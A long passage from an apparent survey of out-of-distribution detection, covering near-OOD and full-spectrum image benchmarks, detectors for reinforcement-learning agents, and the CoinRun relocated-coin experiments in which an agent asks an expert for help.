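The nine methods rank differently in each column. NegPrompt scored best on ImageNet-X and worst on the wildlife photographs. On satellite images of buildings and land use, no method scored above 0.565. The wildlife and satellite tests also vary the camera location or the year, so similar classes may not be the only reason for the low scores.

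### Nearness and the cost of a mistake

In near-OOD benchmarks, "near" means either that an image resembles the training data or that detectors often miss it. Neither shows how much harm a miss would do. When Bitterwolf and colleagues tested a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score, it accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals as ID, often labelling them sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, often labelling them bagels. Both mistakes would be trivial in an app that sorts holiday photographs. In a sea lion survey, the same error rate on fur seals would ruin the count, while doughnuts would probably never appear.

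In the wildlife test, Noda and colleagues randomly assigned animal species to ID or OOD and put photographs without animals in the OOD group. A detector is therefore rewarded for flagging an empty patch of forest. This is reasonable for measuring whether it can recognise what is outside its classes, but a biologist who runs such cameras is unlikely to want an alert for an empty photograph.

Averaging error rates over classes can hide the failures that matter most. Suppose only one of NINCO's 64 classes is dangerous. If a detector goes from catching every image in that class to missing every one, its mean error rate rises by 100/64, or about 1.6 percentage points. Improvements on doughnuts and a few other harmless classes could cancel this out. Bitterwolf and colleagues acknowledge that some errors are less acceptable than others, and they recommend publishing results for every class so that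 readers can check the ones they care about.

In CoinRun, a level with a moved coin and one with a moved platform that the agent never uses could both count as near-OOD, but only moving the coin can make it a mistake for the agent to run to the right.

### The case for near-OOD skill

Even so, a detector that cannot register fine differences will miss the small changes that do matter. If moving a coin doesn't change the detector's score, no threshold can flag the move. Good far-OOD results are weak evidence that a detector can register such changes, since it can do well on textures and plants by relying on differences much larger than a coin.

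There is also some evidence that the skill is general. Zhang and colleagues found that, on ImageNet, methods with better far-OOD results tended to have better near-OOD results too. If sensitivity to small differences also carried over from one kind of difference to another, near-OOD benchmarks would be useful even when their classes are unrelated to the application.

Results from CLIP-based detectors give reason to doubt this. NegPrompt's skill at separating ImageNet's sibling classes did not carry over to animals in wildlife camera images, although both tests involve telling similar classes apart. A coin's position is a different kind of property from an object's class.

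The fur seal results support the same conclusion. The network that accepted 98% of the fur seal photographs as in-distribution had trained on ImageNet-21K, where "fur seal" is a class, before its final training on ImageNet-1K. A similar network that still used the ImageNet-21K classes labelled 92% of the same photographs correctly. The difference between fur seals and sea lions was therefore learnable, but the detector missed it.

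*Fi-ImageNet-1k* tests what such a detector lacks, using vision-language models, which compare an image with class names. The detector flags an image that matches names outside ImageNet better than names inside it. With SigLIP2-g, one of the strongest of these models, the best score based on ImageNet's names alone had an FPR95 of 71.8%. Adding about 20 names of similar things for each class, all written by a language model, lowered it to 51.3%. Using the correct names of the OOD objects lowered it to 6.0%. The model's features already contained most of the fine differences, but the detector needed names that specified which differences were relevant.

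## False alarms on harmless novelty

A detector that detects small differences can also flag harmless inputs, such as a sketch of a dog that the classifier still labels correctly. Standard benchmarks hardly test for this mistake because their in-distribution test images come from the same collection as the training images. A detector could flag every sketch and blurred photograph without lowering its score.

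### Full-spectrum detection

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2023) proposed a stricter test, in which a detector must flag new classes but not flag known classes that appear in a new style or condition. Earlier tests either left out restyled images or counted them as out-of-distribution. Yang, Zhou and Liu object that rewarding a detector for rejecting such images works against the goal of machine learning, which is to generalise beyond the training distribution.

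Zhang and colleagues ran the full-spectrum test on ImageNet in OpenOOD v1.5. They kept the same new classes but added three sets of images of known classes to the ID side. ImageNet-C has photographs with artificial corruptions such as noise and blur, ImageNet-R has images in other styles, and ImageNet-V2 has newly collected photographs. The table gives AUROCs for a ResNet-50. The detection method SHE compares an image's features with a stored pattern for each class.

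| Score | Near-OOD, standard | Near-OOD, full-spectrum | Far-OOD, standard | Far-OOD, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 0.760 | 0.608 | 0.852 | 0.723 |
| GradNorm | 0.730 | 0.627 | 0.903 | 0.835 |
| SHE | 0.738 | 0.612 | 0.909 | 0.830 |

Most methods lost more than 0.10 on the near-OOD sets. MOS, a training method that first sorts classes into broad groups, lost the least, falling from 0.729 to 0.662. SHE had the best full-spectrum result on near-OOD data, 0.697, on a network trained with AugMix's altered images. Newer scores don't clearly do better. In Guglielmo and Masana's 2026 full-spectrum tests, a version of the older ASH method beat their new score.

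The drop for the softmax score is larger than it looks, because nearly half of the ID images in the full-spectrum test are still ordinary photographs. There are 45,000 of these and about 50,000 shifted images. The AUROC is an average over ID images, so the AUROC on the shifted images alone, A, follows from

(45 × 0.760 + 50 × A) / 95 = 0.608

which gives A ≈ 0.47. The detector therefore found a shifted picture of a known class slightly more suspicious, on average, than a picture of a new class.

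The classifier's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 54.4%. By the same calculation, it labelled only about 35% of the shifted images correctly, so many of the test's "false alarms" were for images the classifier had mislabelled.

### New classes without a new style

A detector can also score well on a test of new classes by reacting to style, if the new classes come from a different image collection. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built ImageNet-OOD to separate new classes from changes in style. They took the new classes from ImageNet-21K, whose images were collected the same way as ImageNet-1K's, so the style should change very little.

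They first removed every category above or below a training class in the WordNet tree, such as "frozen dessert", which includes the training class "ice cream". They also removed all organisms, because the tree is unreliable there: "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle but isn't placed above "cattle". Finally, they spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart by eye, and six more checking for mislabelled images. They dropped violas because they look like violins, and aqualungs because nearly every picture of one shows a scuba diver. This left 31,807 images in 637 classes. Because the collection has no animals or plants, it can't be used to test distinctions like the one between fur seals and sea lions.

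Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The table gives average AUROCs for seven of the detectors. In the first two columns, the detector must separate new classes from ordinary ImageNet photographs. In the last three, it must separate ImageNet-OOD's new classes from known classes in a new style or condition.

| Score | OpenImage-O vs ordinary | ImageNet-OOD vs ordinary | ImageNet-OOD vs ImageNet-R | ImageNet-OOD vs sketches | ImageNet-OOD vs corrupted |
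|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.480 | 0.464 | 0.555 |
| Maximum logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.404 | 0.410 | 0.523 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 | 0.389 | 0.399 | 0.515 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.359 | 0.318 | 0.464 |
| ASH | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.462 | 0.418 | 0.515 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.378 | 0.307 | 0.436 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.369 | 0.263 | 0.397 |

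On OpenImage-O, ASH beats the softmax baseline by 0.055 and ViM beats it by 0.043. On ImageNet-OOD, both advantages disappear. The best of the nine detectors on ImageNet-OOD, max-cosine, beats the baseline by only 0.009. It uses the angle between an image's features and a class's weights. OpenImage-O contains different classes as well as images from a different source, so style may not explain the whole change.

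The last three columns show how the detectors handle harmless and harmful changes of appearance together. The energy score rated a restyled picture of a known class as more suspicious than a picture of a new class in about 61% of pairs, and ViM did so in about 64%. The softmax baseline was the best of the nine detectors at this task, but it was still close to chance.

Yang and colleagues tested whether ImageNet-R is easier to detect than ImageNet-OOD only because it is further from the training data. They divided each collection into 100 groups by distance from the nearest ImageNet photograph, measured with a separate network trained on other images without labels. At similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct (which caps unusually large feature values) still detected ImageNet-R more easily than the new classes in ImageNet-OOD, and the difference was statistically significant for all three.

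Detectors have since improved on ImageNet-OOD. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, the best AUROC for separating it from ordinary ImageNet photographs was 0.856 with a ResNet-50 and 0.962 with EVA02-L. As on SSB-hard, EVA02-L's training on ImageNet-21K labels may have helped. These results don't include restyled images of known classes, so a detector could reach 0.962 and still flag most sketches of those classes.

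### A zoomed ostrich and untrained networks

Yang and colleagues illustrate this sensitivity with an ImageNet photograph of an ostrich. A ResNet-50 labelled it correctly with almost 100% confidence, and energy, ViM and ReAct all scored it as more familiar than 99% of the new-class images in ImageNet-OOD. After the researchers zoomed in on the bird, the network still labelled it correctly, with 98% confidence. Judged by confidence, the zoomed picture was more familiar than 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD, but the share fell to 83.7% by energy, 61.6% by ViM and 61.4% by ReAct. An operator who set ViM's threshold to catch 70% of ImageNet-OOD would therefore get a false alarm just from the zoom, though one example can't show how often this happens.

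They also tried the detectors on five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. Nothing is in or out of distribution for an untrained network, so a detector should do no better or worse than chance. On ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was about 0.5, as expected. But the detectors flagged blurred photographs as OOD and scored noisy ones as more in-distribution than clean ones. Blur and noise evidently change even an untrained network's activations.

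This doesn't explain all the false alarms on trained networks. ImageNet-R scored as more familiar than ordinary photographs on untrained networks but less familiar on trained ones, so training must have created or reversed that part of the bias.

### Which inputs deserve an alarm

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag a known class in a new style. *COOkeD* (2025) treats such inputs as in-distribution because the classifier should be able to handle them. Zhang and colleagues add that a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars wouldn't call a blurry dog unknown. They also point out that if the classifier declines to answer whenever the detector flags an input, false alarms stop it from labelling blurry dogs it could have recognised.

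By contrast, *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues for detecting covariate shift because the shift can make a network's results unreliable. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* describes a continuum from benign corruption to artefacts that make the task impossible. For example, a model may still be able to read a slightly noisy medical scan, but not one in which an artefact hides the relevant tissue.

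Sometimes the user wants to detect the shift itself. Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, give the example of detecting AI-generated data. An animal classifier can ignore whether a picture of a cat was generated, because it still shows a cat, but someone checking for fakes needs to know. They also mention hospitals and sensor systems, where a gradual shift can be an early sign that predictions are becoming unreliable.

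Small shifts may be impossible to detect from one image. If a test contains equal numbers of original and shifted images, Gabetni and colleagues note that the lowest possible error rate is

½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If TV is 0.2, even an ideal detector misjudges 40% of single images. A sensor's operator could still notice the drift by comparing many images at once.

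### Defining OOD by the model's mistakes

In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao propose that whether a detector should reject an input depends on the classifier. The detector should accept an input x when the classifier's answer f(x) matches the correct label y, and reject it otherwise. It should still reject every input from a new class, but should reject a restyled picture of a known class only if the classifier gets it wrong.

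Their comparison of classifiers shows why a single rule for all restyled images works badly. The table gives each classifier's accuracy and the share of images that the softmax detector flagged when its threshold was set to flag 5% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. The CLIP models were not trained further on ImageNet.

| Classifier | Accuracy on sketches | Sketches flagged | Accuracy on ImageNet-R | ImageNet-R flagged |
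|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24.1% | 34.3% | 36.2% | 28.4% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 35.5% | 21.6% | 60.6% | 7.7% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 59.6% | 12.6% | 87.7% | 3.9% |

Rejecting all of ImageNet-R would discard correct answers on 36% of the images for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 88% for the largest CLIP model. Accepting all of it would let through wrong answers on the other 64% and 12%. If every ImageNet-R image counts as OOD, the detector scores worse as the classifier improves, because it flags fewer of the images. By Averly and Chao's criterion, a detector should flag fewer images when the classifier makes fewer mistakes.

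They also conclude that mistakes on restyled images are easier to catch when the classifier is more accurate on them. Their evidence for this is weaker than it looks. They measure success with the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted images that the classifier got right with the share of correctly classified images that the detector accepted. Suppose a useless detector accepts everything, and the classifier's accuracy is a. Then

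F1 = 2a / (1 + a)

which is 0.53 at the ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R and 0.93 at the largest CLIP model's. The F1 score can therefore rise a long way with accuracy even if the detector learns nothing about which answers are wrong.

The choice of criterion also changes which detectors look good. Averly and Chao found that the softmax baseline was generally the best of five scores at catching mistakes on known classes. Yang and colleagues also found it best in all their tests of failure detection, where misclassified images of known classes count as OOD along with images of new classes. When ImageNet-R supplied the known-class images, the softmax AUROC rose from 0.480 under the new-class criterion to 0.761 under the failure criterion, compared with 0.664 for energy and 0.671 for ViM under the failure criterion.

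A score can even improve by one criterion and get worse by the other. On ImageNet-OOD and ordinary photographs, the maximum logit beat the softmax score at finding new classes, by 0.805 to 0.798, but lost at finding failures, by 0.841 to 0.869. Four invented images show how this can happen, with higher scores meaning a stronger case for an alarm:

| Image | Softmax alarm score | Maximum-logit alarm score |
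|---|---|---|
| Photograph A, labelled correctly | 1 | 1 |
| Photograph B, labelled correctly | 2 | 2 |
| Photograph C, labelled wrongly | 4 | 1.5 |
| New class | 3 | 3 |

Under the new-class criterion, all three photographs are in-distribution. The maximum logit ranks the new class above all of them, for an AUROC of 1, while the softmax score ranks it above only two, for 0.67. Under the failure criterion, photograph C should also raise an alarm. The softmax score now orders all four pairs correctly, while the maximum logit ranks C below B and orders only three correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75. Yang and colleagues found this pattern in the real scores. The maximum logit hardly changed the ranking of new classes, and its advantage came from scoring misclassified photographs as more familiar.

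The failure criterion also suggests a better way to set the threshold. Researchers usually set it so that 95% of all ID images pass, but Averly and Chao set it so that 95% of the correctly classified ones pass. Misclassified images tend to have higher alarm scores, so leaving them out allows a stricter threshold. With it, all five detectors caught more new-class images, and most of the extra alarms on known classes were for images the classifier had got wrong.

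Defining OOD inputs as those the classifier gets wrong comes closer to capturing harm than defining them by style, but it turns the task into predicting errors. An ordinary photograph that the classifier mislabels should then trigger an alarm, even though nothing about it is new. The definition also treats all mistakes equally, whether the classifier confuses two breeds of dog or overlooks a pedestrian. Applying it requires the correct label, so researchers can use it to evaluate a detector afterwards, but the detector must still rely on a score computed without that label.

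### When known and new classes both change

The full-spectrum test changes the appearance of the known classes but not of the new ones. But outdoors, fog covers both. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this shared change in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* by applying the same 15 kinds of severe corruption to ImageNet photographs and to five OOD datasets. The table gives average AUROCs, with known classes as ID and new classes or textures as OOD. DART is their own method.

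| Score | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 0.869 | 0.728 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.759 | 0.378 |
| ViM | 0.876 | 0.303 |
| DART | 0.961 | 0.891 |

ViM slightly beat the softmax score on clean images but fell far below chance on corrupted ones. ViM and the nearest-neighbour score compare each input with stored information about clean training images. Lee and colleagues suggest that this information no longer fits once corruption moves all the features. The problem also occurs with CLIP, a large pretrained model, where the MCM score fell from 0.964 to 0.814.

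DART uses no training images. It processes the incoming images in batches and keeps two running averages of their features, one for images it takes to be ID and one for those it takes to be OOD. Softmax probabilities provide the first guess about which images belong in which group. After that, DART scores each image by its distances d_ID and d_OOD to the two averages:

RDS(x) = 1 − d_ID / (d_ID + d_OOD)

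An image at distance 2 from the ID average and 6 from the OOD average scores 0.75, and a higher score means a more familiar image. DART regroups the images by this score and updates both averages, so the averages can follow the features as the weather changes. It does this at several layers of the network and averages the scores. It also checks regularly that the two groups haven't swapped places.

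The method's performance depends on the mix of incoming images. In the main tests, half of every batch was OOD, and all of the OOD data came from one dataset. When all five OOD datasets were mixed, the AUROC fell to 0.681. Lee and colleagues report that DART can handle as little as 1% OOD data, but only if a special starting procedure has first found a stable direction. The method also groups images without regard to harm. If a stream contained only known classes, with half the images taken by day and half by night, the two averages could come to represent day and night.

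### Distractors around a robot

A robot experiment shows how hard it can be to tell whether a novelty is harmless. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) trained a robot arm to plug a USB connector into a slot without touching forbidden areas of a motherboard or pressing too hard. A second network, the safety critic, uses two camera images, the arm's state and the proposed move to estimate the risk of an accident and how uncertain that estimate is. If either number is too high, a recovery controller takes over.

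Shithil and Liu tested the critic in unfamiliar surroundings by adding new objects to the scene, rearranging the cables and changing the visual layout around the slot. They kept the task and the definition of an unsafe event the same. They used the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far the critic's internal features were from their average in ordinary runs. This distance averaged about 1.2 in ordinary runs and was above 8.5 in the altered scenes. A detector with a threshold between those values would have flagged the altered scenes whether or not the arm was heading for an accident.

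The distractors made the critic less accurate, even though they look like a clear case of harmless novelty. It caught 57% of unsafe runs, down from 82%, so it missed more than twice as many. False alarms became less common, with the critic leaving 91% of safe runs alone, up from 86%. The average of the two rates fell from 0.84 to 0.74.

The novelty didn't affect the task, but it made the safety critic less reliable. A high feature distance would therefore have been a fair warning about the critic, but a poor guide to which runs were unsafe.

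Shithil and Liu also found that an uncertainty alarm works best when combined with an estimate of risk. While the arm was learning the USB task, an average of 32 unsafe events occurred per three-hour session when only risk triggered recovery, compared with 15 when either risk or high uncertainty did. Adding the uncertainty trigger also raised the finished policy's success rate from 66% to 83%. Across this task and two simulated ones, using both signals led to 31.1% fewer unsafe events than using uncertainty alone.

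### Rare dangers among common novelties

Even a detector that catches most dangerous inputs can produce mainly useless alarms if harmless novelty is common. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, and the numbers are as follows:

| Kind of input | Number | Alarm rate | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel and important | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Novel but harmless | 2,000 | 60% | 1,200 |
| Ordinary | 7,900 | 5% | 395 |
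| Total | 10,000 | | 1,685 |

The share of alarms that matter is

90 / (90 + 1,200 + 395) = 90 / 1,685 ≈ 5.3%

or about one in nineteen. A benchmark that counts every novel input as OOD would give a much better impression, because 1,290 of the 1,685 alarms, or 77%, are for something new.

The alarms are still useful. Someone who checks all 1,685 finds 90 of the 100 important inputs, while someone who checks inputs at random would have to look at about 9,000 to find as many. The best way to improve the detector is to stop it from flagging harmless novelty:

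| Change to the detector | Alarms | Share that matter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,685 | 5.3% |
| Catch all 100 important inputs | 1,695 | 5.9% |
| Flag 1% of ordinary inputs instead of 5% | 1,369 | 6.6% |
| Flag 5% of harmless novelties instead of 60% | 585 | 15.4% |

The 60% rate is invented, and real rates depend heavily on the model. At a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary photographs, Averly and Chao's softmax detector flagged 28.4% of ImageNet-R with a ResNet-50 and 3.9% with the largest CLIP model. Using those rates in the example instead of 60% raises the share of alarms that matter to 8.5% and 16.0%, respectively. The classifiers got some of the flagged pictures wrong, so the rates for harmless pictures alone may be lower.

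The example also assumes that important inputs look unusual. The detector would flag only 5% of them if they looked ordinary to it, as a slightly displaced coin might. Only five of the operator's 1,600 alarms, or 0.3%, would then matter. Checking inputs at random would do better, since one in a hundred matters.

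## Detectors in acting agents and the relocated-coin experiment

A detector gets more information from an agent than from a single image, because it can check whether the surroundings responded to the agent's actions in the usual way. Some detectors score trajectories, which record each state in an episode, the action the agent took in it, and the state and reward that followed. These detectors can be very good at recognising faulty sensors and altered physics, but relocating a coin changes neither the sensors nor the physics.

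### Predicting the next state

*Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) introduced an early benchmark of altered dynamics. Its main detector used a network with a memory to predict how an ordinary episode would continue, and monitored the prediction errors for signs of change.

*OOD-RL-Bench* includes a more recent version of this idea. Several networks learn from ordinary episodes to predict the next state s_(t+1) from the current state s_t and the action a_t. Each network outputs a probability distribution instead of a single guess, and the detector draws several sample predictions ŝ from each distribution. The alarm score is the squared distance between the actual next state and the closest sample:

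S_dyn(t) = min over all samples ‖s_(t+1) − ŝ‖²

Suppose the samples put a falling spacecraft at heights of 9.8, 10.0 and 10.3. If it ends up at 10.1, the closest sample is off by 0.1 and the score is 0.01. If stronger gravity pulls it down to 9.0, even the closest sample is off by 0.8, and the score is 0.64. Taking the minimum keeps the score low whenever the networks gave the actual outcome a high probability.

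The benchmark tests this score and seven others on LunarLander, a simulation in which an agent lands a spacecraft. Eight numbers describe the state: the craft's position, velocity, tilt and spin, and whether each leg touches the ground. The agent can fire one of three engines or none. The detectors learned from 30 ordinary episodes. For each of nine faults, they then scored 20 episodes of up to 500 steps in which the fault began at step 166. The benchmark counts every step from then on as OOD.

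Some detector scores rise over an episode even when nothing is wrong. One of the eight detectors measures how quickly similar trajectories drift apart. Its average AUROC was 0.901 when comparing steps after the fault with steps before it, but the same comparison of late and early steps gave 0.812 on episodes with no fault. *OOD-RL-Bench* therefore compares each faulty step with the same step of a fault-free episode with the same random seed. Under this comparison, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.539.

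The table gives the best detector for each fault. FPR95 is the share of fault-free steps wrongly flagged, with OOD as the positive class.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the sensor readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0% |
| Readings drop to zero at random | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.0% |
| Some readings shuffled over time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0% |
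| All readings jump to a new range | Density estimate | 0.997 | 0.6% |
| Readings arrive several steps late | Dynamics model | 0.697 | 84.6% |
| An engine command gets stuck | Density estimate | 0.919 | 50.9% |
| All motion scaled up | Dynamics model | 0.927 | 17.0% |
| Motion scaled up only when the main engine fires | Dynamics model | 0.636 | 87.6% |
| Motion scaled up gradually | Dynamics model | 0.869 | 48.7% |

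The time-series detector computes statistics such as averages and slopes over a short window of recent steps. It detects the shuffled readings almost perfectly, although each reading still takes its usual values and only the relations between them have changed. Moving the coin also changes a relation between familiar things, but the detector's success with shuffled readings may not carry over to it. Shuffled readings jump in ways that no spacecraft could move, and a level with a relocated coin contains no such jumps.

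The dynamics model is best at detecting large changes in how the craft moves. Its AUROC was 0.608 when the fault multiplied every movement by 1.15, and 0.927 when the multiplier was 2.2. Delayed readings are harder to detect because the craft did pass through every state in the record.

The dynamics model had the highest AUROC averaged over the nine faults, at 0.874, followed by the time-series features at 0.839. But the dynamics model took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm, out of a possible 334, while the time-series detector took 49. The dynamics model's alarm threshold was the highest score on held-out ordinary data. When only the main engine's effect changed, its score did not cross that threshold in any of the 20 episodes.

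These rankings come from one game and one trained agent, so they may not hold elsewhere. *DEEDEE* matched or beat more complex detectors on other benchmarks using only the average over an episode and its similarity to a summary of the training data.

### A moved coin and unchanged physics

In Wibowo and colleagues' scheme, the relocated coin is a shift in initial states, so the transition probabilities p(s_(t+1) | s_t, a_t) stay the same. A player that presses "right" on open ground moves by the usual amount, and a coin in the middle of the level stays where it is, as coins did in training. A dynamics model that has learned these rules predicts the next state as accurately as before, so its score should not rise.

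A model that predicts screen images might briefly signal a relocated coin through its prediction error. CoinRun's screen follows the player, so new parts of the level keep scrolling into view. In training, the coin always appeared near the end wall, so a coin without a wall would contradict the model's prediction, but only in a few pixels and for a step or two. The model also cannot predict which platforms and enemies will come into view next, and its errors on those would usually be larger.

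A model that also predicts when an episode ends could make another error at the end of the level. In training, touching the coin ended the episode, but the coin was next to the wall, so the data don't show which of the two ended it. The model could learn that reaching the wall ends the episode, much as the agent learned to run right. Its prediction would then fail when the agent reached the wall and the game continued, after the agent had already passed the coin.

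Another option is to monitor the agent's behaviour. *DUO* (2026) tests this with diffusion models trained on recorded trajectories. For each model, trajectories from agents at one skill level are in-distribution and those from other levels are OOD. The models easily detected trajectories of random behaviour, with AUROCs of 0.997 to 1.000, but performed close to chance on trajectories from a moderately skilled agent when the in-distribution data contained similar behaviour. The CoinRun agent presents a similar difficulty, because it runs and jumps past the relocated coin just as it ran and jumped in training.

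*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores trajectories by comparing how well two learned models support a step and its reverse. The paper tests the score on corrupted observations, faulty execution of actions and altered dynamics. Moving the coin causes none of these, so the score would probably miss that change too.

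### Asking an expert for help

Detecting a shift is useful only if the agent or someone overseeing it can respond. In *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, Zhao (2026) studied nearly the reverse of the coin problem, making a simulated walker's torso three or five times heavier while the scene looked almost the same. Simple distances between internal features could reveal the change. But penalising unfamiliar plans or retraining the controller either failed to improve the walker's performance or made it worse under normal conditions. Zhao points out that a large distance from the training data does not show which action to change, in what direction or by how much.

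Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, avoided this problem by giving the agent an expert to consult. They trained one agent on CoinRun levels with the coin at the far right, using PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm Langosco and colleagues used. They trained a second agent, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and whenever a detector raised an alarm, the expert chose the action for that one step.

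Trinh and colleagues plotted the agent's average reward against the share of steps at which it asked for help. One method is better than another if it gets a higher average reward at the same rate of asking. They did not penalize the agent for asking, because the cost of an expert's time varies so much between applications.

The first five detectors used the agent's uncertainty about its next action. The policy assigns each action a logit, turns the logits into probabilities and picks an action at random according to them. The agent asked for help when one of these conditions held:

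- The highest action probability was low.
- The highest logit was low.
- The probability of the action it picked was low.
- The logit of the action it picked was low.
- The entropy of the probabilities was high, which happens when they are spread over many actions.

With each of the five uncertainty methods, the agent earned more reward than it did without help, even when it asked very rarely, and the methods did not differ significantly. But the agent mostly asked in the wrong place. It asked most often at the far right wall, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of the level.

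Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent asks for help at the wall because it realises that there is no coin and that the level isn't ending as expected. A simpler possible explanation is that the agent had little or no practice at continuing from the wall, because training episodes ended when it got the coin there. Its action probabilities could spread out in this unfamiliar situation even if the network didn't detect that a coin was missing.

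Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds at percentiles of the scores from the training levels. A threshold that flagged p% of training steps led the agent to ask for help at very close to p% of steps in the new levels, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.5. This estimate is rough because the expert's moves changed some of the situations the agent met, but it suggests that the agent was about as certain of its actions in the new levels as in the training levels.

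### Deep SVDD and random requests

Trinh and colleagues next tried Deep SVDD, which scores an input by its distance from the centre of a learned sphere around the training data. They trained it on observations from the agent's runs through ordinary levels. One version used raw screen images, and the other used the output of the policy's second-to-last layer. They expected the score to rise as soon as the misplaced coin came into view.

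At the same rate of asking, the version that used the agent's features did clearly better than the action-based scores, and the one that used raw images did very slightly better. Trinh and colleagues think the coin may be too small compared with the background, the ground and the enemies. A 5-by-5-pixel coin would fill only 0.6% of a 64-by-64-pixel image.

Trinh and colleagues then compared every method with an agent that asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step. Random requests clearly beat all the action-based scores and roughly matched Deep SVDD. The feature-based version of Deep SVDD triggered requests throughout the level, not just at the wall, but they found no correlation between these requests and the appearance of the coin.

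Random requests do well because some of them come early. Suppose a run lasts 200 steps, the expert can steer the agent to the coin during 40 of them, and the agent asks for help at a random 20% of steps. On average, 8 of its 40 requests come while the expert can steer it to the coin, compared with none if it makes all 40 at the wall.

Comparing a detector-equipped agent with the unaided agent is a weak test of the detector, because the expert knows about the coin and handing over control can raise the reward no matter what triggered the alarm. Comparing it instead with an agent that asks for help at random, the same number of times, removes much of that benefit from the result.

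### Helpers trained on the relocated coin

To find out how much better a detector could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two helper policies on the test levels. At each step, a helper chose whether the agent or the expert would act, and it learned from the reward. This method is impractical because it requires access to the new levels in advance, but it shows what was possible with the same agent and expert. Both helpers did far better than all the other methods, and better than the expert acting alone.

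One helper used raw screen images, and the other used the agent's second-last layer. They asked for help at these rates:

| Input to the helper | Coin present | Coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw images | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The first helper shows that a network can learn to recognise the coin from the screen and use that to decide when to make requests. Deep SVDD failed on the same images even though they contained the information it needed. It had no labels or rewards from the new levels, so nothing in its training singled out the coin.

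The second helper asked more often when the coin was absent. If the coin were present in 20% of frames, to take an invented figure, the share of its requests that came with a coin would be

0.2 × 0.061 / (0.2 × 0.061 + 0.8 × 0.134) ≈ 10%

A request from this helper would be evidence against the coin being present, yet the requests were still very valuable. Trinh and colleagues observed that the helper tended to ask near ledges, where the expert could choose between walking on and jumping. Many coins in its training levels were on ledges. A helper can therefore earn a high reward by recognising places where the expert is useful, without detecting what has changed.

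### Does the agent represent the coin?

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state apparently does not represent the coin at all. This would explain why detectors based on its action probabilities and features worked so poorly. If a screen with a coin and the same screen without one produced identical features, no detector that used only those features could tell the two screens apart.

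The helper's behaviour is weak evidence for such a strong conclusion. Reinforcement learning rewards a helper for finding a strategy that works, not for using all the information in its input. Once asking near ledges worked well, learning to recognise the coin may have added little reward. The two rates also fit the ledge explanation poorly. If coins are often on ledges and the helper asks near ledges, it should ask more often when a coin is present, yet it asked less than half as often. The features may contain some information about the coin, or the frames with and without a coin may differ in other ways.

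Langosco and colleagues' invisible-coin baseline provides evidence on the other side. Even agents trained with the coin always at the end hit it more often than they would have by accident. If that difference is real, the coin must have affected the second-to-last layer, because the policy computes its action probabilities from the numbers there. If those numbers were the same with and without the coin, the probabilities would be the same too, and the agent would hit the coin only as often as in the baseline.

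Interpreting the result requires a good baseline. In a similar experiment, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a trained agent on 50,000 *CoinRun* levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a scripted agent that only moved or jumped to the right. With so many levels, the difference is very unlikely to be chance. But the trained agent had also learned to avoid enemies and lava, and an agent that survives longer passes more coins. Armstrong and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation for the whole difference.

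An invisible-coin test avoids this problem if the same trained agent plays the same levels with the coin visible and hidden. Shah and colleagues' agent earned nearly the same reward either way, which supports Trinh and colleagues, but that agent used a different learning algorithm and had a memory. The three groups also trained their agents separately, so one agent might respond slightly to the coin while another ignores it.

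More direct evidence comes from examining a network trained on CoinRun. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained an agent with PPO for about 2 billion time steps and looked for recognisable features in its convolutional layers, which process the image region by region. They grouped the activity of the third of five such layers into a small number of directions, then inspected the parts of the screen that activated each direction most strongly. One direction responded to coins, and others responded to buzzsaws, walls and the edges of platforms.

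The coin feature also seemed to affect the critic, which estimates the chance of completing the level. In one frame, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background happened to be next to a wall. Hilton and colleagues found that the network mistook it for a coin, and the estimate rose from 95% to 98% for one step.

This need not contradict Langosco and colleagues' finding that the coin made no discernible difference to their critic, because they averaged over many images, and a small effect in a few frames could easily disappear in the average. Their maps of the pixels that most influenced the critic highlighted the end wall most clearly and the coin occasionally, so they could not rule out that the coin had some influence.

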